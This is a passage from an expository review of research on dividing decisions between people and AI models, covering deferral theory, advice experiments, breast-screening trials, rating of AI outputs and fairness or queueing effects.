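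Greenwood and colleagues simulated retraining on random problems in which the best action was a weighted sum of the features. Retraining found the best delegate 39% of the time when the person and the machine each had access to one feature, and 52% of the time when each had access to six. The rate was highest (86%) when the machine had six features and the person had one, and lowest (26%) when the person had six and the machine had one. Even when retraining missed the best delegate, the result was usually almost as good, at least when there were many features.

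### How well people choose what to hand over

The theory assumes that people know whether they or the machine would do better on each category. In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption with 449 online workers. Each had to choose one of ten labels for each of 100 photographs and earned five cents per correct answer. Some workers could hand photographs to an image-recognition network. These workers knew the network's overall accuracy but did not see its answers.

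The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the network had chosen which photographs to pass to a person. It would have passed on any photograph for which its confidence was below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone.

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| Network alone | 77.0% |
| People choose what to hand to the network | 74.0% |
| Network chooses what to hand to people | 87.0% |

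When people chose, the gain was small enough to be due to chance, and they still did worse than the network alone. When the network chose, 143 of the 146 pairs did at least as well as the network alone. Even always picking a correct answer when either the person or the network had one would have reached only 89.9% accuracy. The network delegated better than people did because its confidence was well calibrated, averaging 76.9%, almost the same as its accuracy. However, the people paired with it had labelled all 100 photographs, so the experiment did not test how they would work if they received only the ones that were hard for the network.

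Reluctance to use the network does not fully explain the workers' choices. Among fairly easy photographs, they handed over the harder ones more often, as they should. But among photographs that fewer than 70% of people could label, difficulty had no effect on how often workers handed them over.

In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. Fügener and colleagues advised some of them to hand the network every photograph they rated below 4, and most followed the advice. Their accuracy was 1.9 percentage points higher than that of people without the advice, a difference that could be due to chance. When the system enforced the rule, accuracy was 2.7 points higher, but still not clearly better than the network alone. People without the advice were more accurate when they were more certain. Of the photographs they kept, they were right on 43% at level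 1, 52% at level 2, 68% at level 3 and 87% at level 4. But about one in eight of the answers they were certain about was wrong, and a rule based on certainty would not send those photographs to the network.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants were much more likely to hand over a decision if they believed the AI would get it right. The effect was strongest for grammar and weakest for questions about images, which they already often handed over. General trust in automation also predicted delegation, while knowledge of AI had no reliable effect. People who misjudge a model's strengths will therefore tend to hand over the wrong cases.

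Recent language models can choose well when they decide whether they or a person should act. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model and a person moved separate figures through a maze towards a shared target, and the model decided who moved each turn. Three models that could solve the maze alone involved the person in about 80% of first moves when the person had the shorter route, and almost never otherwise. A weaker model involved the person often, wherever the two figures stood. The only human players were four of the paper's authors, and a maze makes it unusually easy to see who has the advantage.

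### When a better adviser is less trusted

When a model gives advice, people see its answer on every case, including those where they feel sure of their own. Earlier experiments suggest that people lose trust in a model that often contradicts them on such cases, even if their own answers are wrong. Hasan Amin, Yin and Khanna turn this into a formula. People keep their own answer when their confidence is above some threshold. Otherwise they adopt the model's answer with probability r, the share of their confident cases on which the model agrees with them.

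Suppose a person is wrong on 40% of the cases they feel unsure about. On those cases, they adopt a model's answer as often as the model agrees with them on the cases they feel confident about. Model A is wrong on 25% of the unsure cases and agrees with the person on 90% of the confident ones, so the person's error rate on unsure cases is 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 40% = 26.5%. Model B is wrong on only 15% of the unsure cases but agrees on just half of the confident ones, so the error rate is 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 40% = 27.5%. The person makes more errors with Model B, even though it is more accurate on the unsure cases, because they adopt its answers less often.

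Their theorem describes how sharp this conflict is for a single model. When the model is adjusted in the direction that most quickly increases its agreement with people on cases where they are confident, its loss on cases where they are unsure rises by at least a certain amount per unit of agreement gained. This minimum increases as the model approaches the one that agrees best, and it has no upper limit if the two goals keep conflicting. It is also higher when people's confident judgments are less accurate. The proof covers simple models with a standard training loss.

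The conflict also results from limited capacity. A model flexible enough to tell the cases where the person is confident from those where the person is unsure could agree with the person on the first group and be right on the second. Hasan Amin and colleagues get a similar effect with two models. One learns to match people's answers on cases where they are confident, the other learns the correct answers on cases where they are unsure, and the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident.

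They tested this on the photographs of objects and dog breeds described earlier. The people were simulated. Their answers followed error patterns from a pilot study with 4,644 labels, and their confidence was based on how much the labellers agreed on similar images. Each simulated person had a threshold between 0.6 and 0.8 and relied on the model according to the formula. Without the model, they were right 65.1% of the time.

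| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Trained for cases people are unsure about | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two-model system | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The two-model system raised the team's accuracy by 6.0 points over ordinary training and by 4.2 points over the best single model, which the paper reports as relative gains of 9% and 6%. But the system on its own would have been right on 82.6% of the images, so the people lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. The system also had two networks while the others had one, so some of its gain probably comes from extra capacity.

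The simulation assumed a link between agreement and trust, so its results can't show that real people would respond this way. A system that agrees with people on purpose also repeats their confident mistakes. Anyone who knew this might reasonably stop treating its agreement as a reason to trust it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also trust a model and still use its advice badly. Suppose a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a model each flag 70% of ill patients and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%. If the two work from independent evidence, a second flag raises it to 83%. But if both flags are based on the same shadow on an X-ray, the probability stays at 6.5%. A doctor who mistakes the flags for independent evidence will put the probability at 83% and may start a treatment that the patient very likely doesn't need.

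*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, by Saurabh Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, works out when this mistake makes advice harmful. A person and a model each estimate the same quantity by averaging pieces of evidence. The overlap s is the share of the model's evidence that the person already has. *Precision*, which is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, measures how much evidence there is. Let t₀ be the precision of what everyone knows at the start, tₚ that of the person's evidence and tₘ that of the model's, and let T be the sum of all three. The expected squared errors are then

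- person alone: 1/(t₀ + tₚ)
- model alone: 1/(t₀ + tₘ)
- person who treats the advice as independent: 1/T + 2s·tₘ/T²

If the two had no evidence in common, the last formula would be just 1/T, so its second term is the loss due to the overlap. Part of that loss is unavoidable because shared evidence adds less information, and the rest comes from counting the shared evidence twice.

This gives three cases, with boundaries at overlaps of ½ and ½ + tₚ/(2(t₀ + tₚ)). The second boundary is 75% when t₀ and tₚ both equal 1. The table uses those values and shows which arrangement is best as the model's precision tₘ grows.

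| Overlap | Person alone is best | Person with advice is best | Model alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (45%) | Never | tₘ below 1.55 | tₘ above 1.55 |
| Intermediate (67%) | tₘ below 0.68 | tₘ from 0.68 to 1.10 | tₘ above 1.10 |
| High (85%) | tₘ below 1 | Never | tₘ above 1 |

With low overlap, even a weak model provides mostly new evidence, so its advice helps. With intermediate overlap, a weak model's advice does harm, and advice helps only if the model is good enough. With high overlap, advice is never the best arrangement. For example, at 85% overlap and a precision of 0.5, advice raises the person's squared error from 0.50 to about 0.54.

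A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse with advice than without it, or worse than the model alone. In this theory, all the harm comes from how people use the advice, so training people, or giving them a display that separates new evidence from old, could remove the harm. Saurabh Amin and colleagues also suggest training models to predict what people miss. They have not measured the overlap in a real workplace, so it is unclear which professions fall into which case.

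### What happens when people get advice

Professional radiologists make this mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that tested how radiologists' performance changed when they were given an AI's predictions and when they were given contextual information the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but the predictions made no difference on average.

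The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. Giving the predictions too little weight can limit the harm from counting the same evidence twice, but it loses useful information when the AI has detected something the radiologist has not. The researchers conclude that unless radiologists can correct both errors, the best design assigns most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI advice.

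Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky later developed a way to design such a division without modelling how people think. They used it in the fact-checking experiment described earlier, where advice also added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases. Using the method requires knowing how often people are right at each level of AI confidence. Saurabh Amin and colleagues point out that this is enough only if people's accuracy depends on nothing else about the AI's signal, an assumption that usually fails when people and the AI share evidence.

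Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, has since written an editorial with the physician Eric Topol arguing that radiologists and AI should have clearly divided tasks, the Radiological Society of North America reported (RSNA, 2025). Screening programmes have also begun to test this approach.

The largest pooled analysis is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of them did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Combinations showed this loss on tasks that involved making decisions and did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content.

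Combining people with the AI produced a gain when people alone were better than the AI, and a loss when the AI alone was better. This may be because people who are good at a task are also better at judging which of the AI's answers to accept. In most of these experiments, people saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so the average applies much better to AI advice than to teams that divide the cases.

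## Results where work has been divided in practice

Breast screening is where people and models have shared decisions on the largest scale. Screening programmes X-ray women who have no symptoms, and about six in a thousand have cancer. In Germany, Sweden and the UK, two people normally read each scan independently. If they disagree, or in some places if either finds the scan suspicious, an *arbitration* or consensus meeting decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Most of this effort goes into normal scans, and readers are scarce. The UK has a 30% shortfall of clinical radiologists, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026).

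A programme can give a model part of the reading in several ways:

- **Clearing:** the model declares low-risk scans normal, and nobody reads them.
- **Setting the number of readers:** one radiologist reads the scans that the model scores as lower-risk, and two read the others.
- **Replacing a reader:** the model takes the place of one of the two people, and other people arbitrate.
- **Deferral:** the model gives a verdict where it is confident and leaves the remaining scans to radiologists.

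Four large studies cover these arrangements. A Spanish trial, summarised in OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, tested clearing. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on the Swedish MASAI trial, in which a model set the number of readers. Warren and colleagues used a Google model as the second reader of past scans from two London centres. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed a deferral system through routine screening in Germany. In the table, the first number in each pair is for double reading by people and the second is for reading with the model.

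| Study | Arrangement | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | Change in human readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | Clearing | 31,301 | 6.3 → 7.3 | Up nearly 15% | −63.6% |
| Sweden | One reader or two | 105,915 | 5.0 → 6.4 | 19.4 → 20.9 | −44.2% |
| UK | Model as second reader | 45,602 | 7.6 → 7.8 | 42 → 39 | −46% |
| Germany | Deferral | 461,818 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 38.3 → 37.4 | Not measured |

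All four studies compared the team with people alone. None had a model-only arm, so none can show complementarity.

### Deferral in routine screening

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues described CoDoC, an early medical test of deferral, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2023). CoDoC leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. It uses past cases with known outcomes to find the range of model scores at which clinicians have been more reliable than the model, and sends new cases in that range to clinicians. On records from UK breast screening, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading with arbitration, with the same rate of missed cancers and 66% less clinical work. On tuberculosis X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of five commercial models.

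The researchers compared CoDoC with clinicians alone and with models alone, so its gains count as complementarity. But the clinicians had made their decisions before the system existed, so the test could not show how they would read a workload made up only of uncertain cases. Later studies in the UK's National Health Service (NHS) tested Google's mammography model as a second reader instead.

The German study used a weak form of deferral in daily practice. Software from the company Vara tagged 57% of scans as normal and 1.5% as highly suspicious, and did not classify the rest. Radiologists still read every scan. If they judged a scan normal that the software had tagged as highly suspicious, an alert prompted them to look again. Otherwise, they were not shown which scans it had found suspicious.

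Radiologists saw this alert 2,233 times and changed their minds 1,077 times. These changes led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Of the women recalled after an alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in that group. Because the alert came after the radiologist's own reading, the radiologist's and the model's assessments stayed separate until they conflicted. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were for women who had cancer.

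The comparison with ordinary double reading is less secure, because radiologists chose which scans to read with the software. Some used it for scans tagged as normal and then switched to their usual program for the harder ones. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan to correct for this. They gave most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without the software, judging by the pair of readers and the tag. Without this correction, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000 women and the control group had 38.4, so the finding that recalls did not rise depends on the weighting.

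The extra cancers found included about 0.6 *in situ* cancers per 1,000 women, in which the abnormal cells had not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these cancers never cause harm, so finding them leads to unnecessary treatment. The rise in invasive cancers found, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance.

### Scans that nobody reads

German radiologists also read the scans tagged as normal, so the study shows roughly what would have happened if the model alone had cleared them. Among 154,891 such scans in the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers and recalled 1,885 women who did not have cancer. Even without counting the time saved, clearing these scans would have been better if one missed cancer counts less than about 94 unnecessary recalls. Eisemann and colleagues also simulated clearing every scan tagged as normal, and still found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group,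 with 15% fewer recalls.

The 20 cancers found are a minimum, because radiologists may have missed others on these scans. A "normal" tag may also make people look less carefully. Radiologists found one cancer per 7,700 normal-tagged scans in the AI group and one per 4,300 in the control group, where they read without the software. These rates are based on 20 and 25 cancers, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the software, so they are only weak evidence that the tag makes people less careful.

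The Spanish trial tested clearing more directly by putting every woman's scans through two processes. In the usual process, two radiologists read the scans. In the other, the model cleared about two-thirds of the scans and radiologists double-read the rest with its support. Together the two processes found 252 cancers. Usual reading missed 54 of these, and the process with the model missed 24.

The model had cleared 11 of those 24 cancers as low-risk, so no radiologist looked at them in that process. Radiologists who had the model's help missed the other 13. Nine of the 11 were on tomosynthesis scans, which produce a three-dimensional image of the breast. Clearing may be riskier for such scans, but that depends on what share of all scans they made up. In a clinic that relied on the model to clear scans, the 11 cancers would have gone undetected until the next screening round or until symptoms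 appeared. The trial revealed them because radiologists also read every scan in the usual way.

AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the gain came with a rise in recalls of nearly 15%. The trial had no model-only arm, so it can't show whether the radiologists' reading of the remaining third improved on the model's own decisions.

### One reader or two

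The MASAI trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to a process in which a model first scored each mammogram for risk. In the second group, one radiologist read the lower-risk mammograms, two read the higher-risk ones, and the model marked suspicious spots for them. This took 1.15 readings per woman, compared with 2.07 under double reading. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the model and 262 without it, while the number of women recalled who did not have cancer was nearly the same (772 with the model and 765 without it).

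In MASAI, as in the retinopathy study, the model moved human effort towards harder cases. But it also gave advice by marking images, and the trial cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. This matters because radiologists in the advice experiment described earlier gained nothing on average from AI predictions.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the model and 1.76 without it. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its main aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20%.

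Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening finds, with interval cancers counted as missed:

- with the model, 338/(338 + 82) = 80.5%
- double reading, 262/(262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of this rise comes from the extra cancers found at screening. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 338/(338 + 93) = 78.4%.

Two random groups of this size should contain about the same number of women with cancer, but by the end of follow-up, 420 women had a diagnosis in the group screened with the model and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 or so are probably cancers that double reading would find in a later round. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found the types of cancer somewhat reassuring, because about half of the additional in situ cancers were high-grade and there was no increase in the lowest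 grade. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that MASAI did not measure deaths from breast cancer or unnecessary diagnoses.

Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

### What arbitration removes

When a model replaces one of two readers, people still decide whether to act on its recalls. Many earlier studies simulated this step, but Warren and colleagues had 22 readers carry it out, working in pairs on 8,732 cases. Each case came with the original first reader's decision and either the original second reader's or the model's. The researchers knew which women developed cancer over the following 39 months, so they could see whether the model had flagged cancers that people missed at the time.

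Before arbitration, at least one reader had flagged about 33% of the cancers that appeared between screenings or at the next screening when the model was the second reader, and about 14% when both readers were people. After arbitration, the shares fell to 8% and 6%, so replacing a reader with the model did little to detect cancers earlier.

The arbiters did well at their main task, overruling 2,307 of the model's 3,124 recalls of women without cancer. They also overruled 93 recalls of women who had cancer or went on to develop it, 80 of whom had an interval cancer or a cancer found at the next screening. About 96% of their overrulings were therefore correct, but nearly all the women were healthy, so judging by accuracy alone favours overruling. Arbitration removed about 25 false alarms for each correct recall it lost, and whether this was worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed cancer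 is than a false alarm.

Some of those 93 recalls might not have led to a diagnosis. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these cases the model had marked only other places. In three-quarters of the 93 cases, the arbiters also had scans from earlier years, which the model does not analyse, and they may have seen that nothing had changed.

Arbitration can cancel out a model's ability to detect cancers that people miss. If other people with similar training decide all the disagreements, these cases go back to readers who are worse than the model at judging them. Warren and colleagues suggest sending a woman straight to recall when the model is very confident. In the UK's GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers instead reviewed the scans that only the model would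 have recalled, with instructions to recall women even for subtle changes.

Simulations can miss the effect of human arbitration. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested one version of Google's model on 115,973 past mammograms. In a simulation, replacing the second reader with the model increased cancer detection by 17.7%. With real arbiters, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

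Arbitration also takes up some of the time that the model saves. The number of arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the centre that arbitrates only disagreements. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 40%, on the assumption that an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading. (The published counts give about 34% on that assumption.)

### The missing comparison

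A trial that compares people using a model only with people working alone cannot show whether the people improved on the model. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors scored 74% without help and 76% with access to GPT-4, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Without that last score, the model would seem to have added almost nothing, when in fact the doctors failed to use most of what it could offer.

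In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish screening study, two radiologists and a model independently read the scans of 55,581 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reports that one radiologist plus the model led to 261 cancer diagnoses, two radiologists to 250, and the model as the only first reader to 246. Bothou, Bolou and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Early Breast Cancer Detection* that the model on its own was non-inferior to two radiologists, meaning it was not worse by more than a margin set in advance.

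The pair found more cancers than either the two radiologists or the model, but this is weaker evidence of complementarity than it seems. A flag from either member of the pair sent the scan to a consensus discussion, so the pair flagged every scan the model flagged, plus others, and could not have found fewer cancers than the model. The pair would show complementarity only if the extra cancers it found outweighed any extra false alarms and reading time. Radiologists also made the final decision about every flagged scan, so even the model-only arm included human judgement.

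Researchers can test how a model would perform alone without letting it decide on its own which patients to recall. They can have it score every scan, work out afterwards what it would have decided, and follow the women long enough to learn about cancers that only the model flagged. The study of 115,973 mammograms did this with 39 months of follow-up. The model's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity (the share of healthy women it did not flag) was 94.3%, against 95.2%. The model is not clearly better or worse on these figures, because it finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms.

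Such comparisons can also overstate a model's accuracy by counting a flag on the right woman even when it marks the wrong place. On the London scans, the Google model flagged 27% of the women who later had interval cancers. When a flag counted only if it marked the right place, the figure fell to 16%.

CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that England began a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026 and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years. There is a strong case for recording the model's own verdicts in a trial of that size, because they would show which scans still need a person.

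### A fixed rule in Utah

Breast screening uses a score to select scans for human attention, but a rule can also divide work by type of case, before any model has scored it. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes an example. Since October 5, an AI from Nolla Health has been able to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, choosing only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews decisions after they are made. After that, physicians check a weekly sample.

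This design assumes that the model is reliable throughout a region defined by the condition and the drug. The short list makes that assumption safer by limiting the harm from a wrong choice, but it doesn't make wrong choices less frequent. Someone or something also has to recognise cases outside the region. A patient with another skin disease that looks like acne might get an acne treatment because the model failed to detect that the case was outside the region.

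Loosening review also assumes that early patients resemble later ones and that a few hundred cases are enough to reveal problems. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true error rate could still be around 3%, and after 500 it could still be about 0.6%. Catching rare errors would then depend on the weekly sample. If the model made a serious mistake with one patient in 200 and physicians checked 20 prescriptions a week, they would see one about every ten weeks.

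Approval is also a weak test of the model, because a physician who sees a proposed prescription before deciding may accept one they would not have chosen. To compare the team with the physician alone and the model alone, a study would need some physicians to prescribe without seeing the model's choice.

### Checking the outputs of AI systems

AI developers divide work in a similar way when they check their systems' answers. People rate answers for accuracy and safety, and developers use these ratings to train and test models. Other models can do much of the rating more cheaply, so developers have to decide which answers people should still rate.

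In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2026), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided the task of checking whether statements in AI outputs are true between an AI rater and people. Their system keeps the AI rater's verdict when its confidence is high and uses human ratings for the rest. This was more accurate than using AI ratings or human ratings alone. Giving the human raters an AI assistant improved the results further, though they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, and judged better when it showed only search results and evidence.

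Such gains were hard to repeat in a larger test. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of items, and a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 12.7% of items, so picking the right answer whenever either had it would have raised accuracy to 78.0%.

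One study tested routers, which choose between a human's answer and a model's, on 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and human-model pairing. Most of the routers chose based on confidence. Even when the researchers picked the best router for each combination after seeing the test results, average accuracy was 0.3 points below that of the human or the model alone, whichever was more accurate. Routing was more accurate than either alone in some combinations, but not consistently.

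Part of the problem was that the confidence measures did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the Sonnet model's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The corresponding figure for agreement among the human raters was 64%. A router based on the question's content caught more of the model's errors than one based on the model's consistency, but it also replaced more correct answers with wrong ones.

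The 78% ceiling also overstates what any router could achieve. If two people guess on yes-or-no questions, each is right half the time, but at least one of them is right on 75% of questions. No router could use that 25-point gap, because nothing distinguishes the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. Some of the human corrections in this study were probably lucky guesses too. Shi and colleagues also chose tasks on which models scored below 70%, so that people would have something to add.

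Assistance made people's answers more like the model's. In one version, raters saw three possible answers from the model. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% without help and 61.7% with it), but on the items the Sonnet model got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In another version, a Gemini model split the task into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The researchers did not assign the groups at random, so the assistance may not explain the whole difference.

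For a team that divides the work, the fall in accuracy when the model is wrong matters more than overall accuracy, because those are the only cases where a person can improve on the model. Shi and colleagues suggest asking people for their judgement before showing them any advice, as the German screening alert does.

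## What changes after the work is divided

A division that lowers the average loss can still raise the loss for some of the people whose cases the team decides. The conditions the division relied on also change, because the people making decisions start to see a different mix of cases and developers keep replacing the model.

### Who loses

Donahue and colleagues prove that a team that beats both the person and the model cannot also beat the person in every region. The proof uses their assumption that the team's loss in region i is (1 − wᵢ)aᵢ + wᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ is the model's loss, hᵢ is the person's and wᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the team did beat the person in every region. Then for every i,

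(1 − wᵢ)aᵢ + wᵢhᵢ < hᵢ, which means (1 − wᵢ)(aᵢ − hᵢ) < 0

Since 1 − wᵢ is never negative, aᵢ must be below hᵢ in every region. Involving the person therefore cannot lower the loss in any of them, so the team does not beat the model.

In the third scenario, where doctors and a model grade the severity of a disease, the team does better overall than either alone. In region 1, the average error falls from 1.15 grades with doctors alone to 0.44 with the team. In region 2, it rises from 0.35 to 0.46, because the model gets a quarter of the weight there and its average error is 0.45 grades higher than the doctors'.

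The paper describes the result as at least one group doing worse than with the person alone, but the proof shows only that at least one group does not do better. Where the person is better than the model, the team's loss exceeds the person's by (1 − wᵢ)(aᵢ − hᵢ), which is zero if the person decides every case there. The harm in this example comes from poor allocation. If the doctors decided every case in region 2, its loss would stay at 0.35 and the team's average loss would fall from 0.45 to 0.39.

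When human effort counts as a loss, though, even the best division can leave a group worse off. In the photograph example, if each reading by the doctor counts as more than a tenth of a mistake, the best division leaves blurred photographs to the program. Patients with blurred photographs then face a 20% error rate instead of the doctor's 10%. Cataracts blur photographs of the retina and are more common in old age, so most of these patients would be older, even if the router never used age. Regions can also track race or sex indirectly.

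A group can lose while the gap between groups narrows. In the third scenario, the losses in the two regions differ by 0.80 for the doctors alone and by only about 0.02 for the team. The gap can also widen, as in another example from Donahue and colleagues with three regions of equal size:

| | Person | Model | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.895 |
| Region 2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
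| Region 3 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Largest gap | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.845 |

In the table, the team has the lowest average loss but also the largest gap. This is possible because the model is better than the person both in the region where the team does worst and in the region where it does best. If the person were better in the team's worst region and the model in its best, the team's loss would be no higher than the model's in the first region and no lower in the second, so the team's gap could not exceed the model's. If the roles were reversed, the team's gap could not exceed the person's.

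### What equal error rates cost

Mozannar and colleagues let a builder require that the team's error rate in each demographic group equal its error rate among everyone else. The drawbacks of this requirement depend on how the team meets it.

Suppose the two regions in the third scenario are two demographic groups, and the requirement applies to each group's average loss. Perfect allocation gives losses of 0.20 in region 1 and 0.35 in region 2, an overall average of 0.275. The router cannot get region 2 below 0.35, so it can equalise the groups only by making region 1 worse. To do that, it would have to send about 16% of region 1's patients to doctors, who do badly there. This would raise the overall average to 0.35 without helping either group.

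For the photographs, no router can meet the requirement of equal error rates, because whoever grades them, the error rate is between 1% and 5% on sharp photographs and between 10% and 20% on blurred ones. Five independent readings of each blurred photograph could nearly close the gap by reducing the error rate to about 0.9%, close to the program's 1% on sharp ones. Equalising error rates therefore sacrifices a lot of accuracy when the only way to do it is to worsen results for the better-off group, but may take only extra time when the organisation can improve results for the worse-off group.

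A weaker requirement is that no group does worse than it did with the person alone. Perfect allocation meets it without losing accuracy, as long as there is no penalty for using human effort. Neither requirement separates missed disease from false alarms, so two groups could have equal error rates while one has far more missed disease.

### When the person is absent or replaced

A model trained for a team can perform poorly on cases the person handles well. In the three-region example, rule B makes the best team because it fails only on the left region, where the person does well. If nobody takes those cases, rule B errs on 40% of all cases, compared with 25% for rule A.

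Suppose the person is unavailable for a share q of the cases. The team's error is then 2% + 38q points with rule B and 7.5% + 17.5q points with rule A. The two are equal when q is about 27%, so rule B is better only if the person can take more than about 73% of the cases meant for them. The builder could also use rule B and switch to rule A whenever the person is away, which limits the error during absences to 25%.

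Replacing the person can expose the same weakness, even when nobody is absent. Suppose a new person errs on 30% of the left region, 20% of the middle and 5% of the right. Their overall error is 20.25%, lower than the previous person's 23.5%. But if rule B stays in place, the team's error rises from 2% to 12%, because the new person is weak on the cases the model leaves to them. Under rule A, the team's error would be 1.25%.

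### Queues

A person who has a backlog is only partly available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* works out when a language model should pass a question to experts who can handle only so many at a time. Each wrong answer from the model costs cₑ, each review has a fee, and each waiting question adds a cost for every round it waits. Let M(b) be the full cost of adding one more question to a queue of b, including the delay it causes to later ones. The best policy defers when the model's accuracy at its current level of confidence is below

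1 − M(b)/cₑ

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for a review and 0.01 for each round of waiting, and the expert finishes one question every two rounds on average. If no more questions arrive, a question that joins an empty queue takes about 2 rounds, so M is 0.12 and the system should defer when the model's accuracy is below 88%. If ten questions are already waiting, a new one takes about 22 rounds, so M is 0.32 and the threshold drops to 68%. With twenty waiting, it drops to 48%. If more questions will arrive, the thresholds are lower still, because each deferral also delays those.

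The paper compared policies on medical exam questions, using a small Qwen language model. When the experts could clear each question before the next round, a policy that accounted for their queue did no better than one that ignored it. When they could not, accounting for the queue was essential to keep costs low.

When the queue is full, the model has to answer everything itself. This is a particular problem for a model trained to work in a team, because the overflow consists of the cases it was trained to leave to experts. Rule B would get every overflowing case from the left region wrong. The paper assumes that experts are always right, however long the queue. Real experts may hurry when work piles up, in which case a long queue would make asking them less useful as well as slower.

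### Whether people keep their old error rates

A router usually relies on error rates measured when people saw every case. Once the work is divided, people see only the cases routed to them, and this can change how they perform even if their skill stays the same.

People tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, a well-known finding in visual search research. Dividing the work changes how rare the target is. Suppose 6 in 1,000 women have cancer and a model clears 600 of their scans without missing any. The 400 scans left for radiologists then contain cancer at a rate of 15 per 1,000, so the radiologists may miss fewer cancers but recall more healthy women. If the model instead sends the obvious cancers straight to recall and leaves the other scans to radiologists, cancer is rarer in the scans they read and harder to see. A router that relies on error rates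 measured before the work was divided would probably be wrong in both arrangements, but in opposite directions.

People also tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a workshop in which 197 radiologists read mammograms. Their specificity fell from 82.7% early in the morning to 71.7% by late morning, so out of 1,000 healthy women they would have wrongly flagged 173 at first and 283 later. The paper also identifies nine of the 2,571 people who labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs whose accuracy fell by more than 10 points between the first and second halves of their sessions, although they had passed the dataset's attention checks. Such large drops therefore seem to be rare on a short and easy task.

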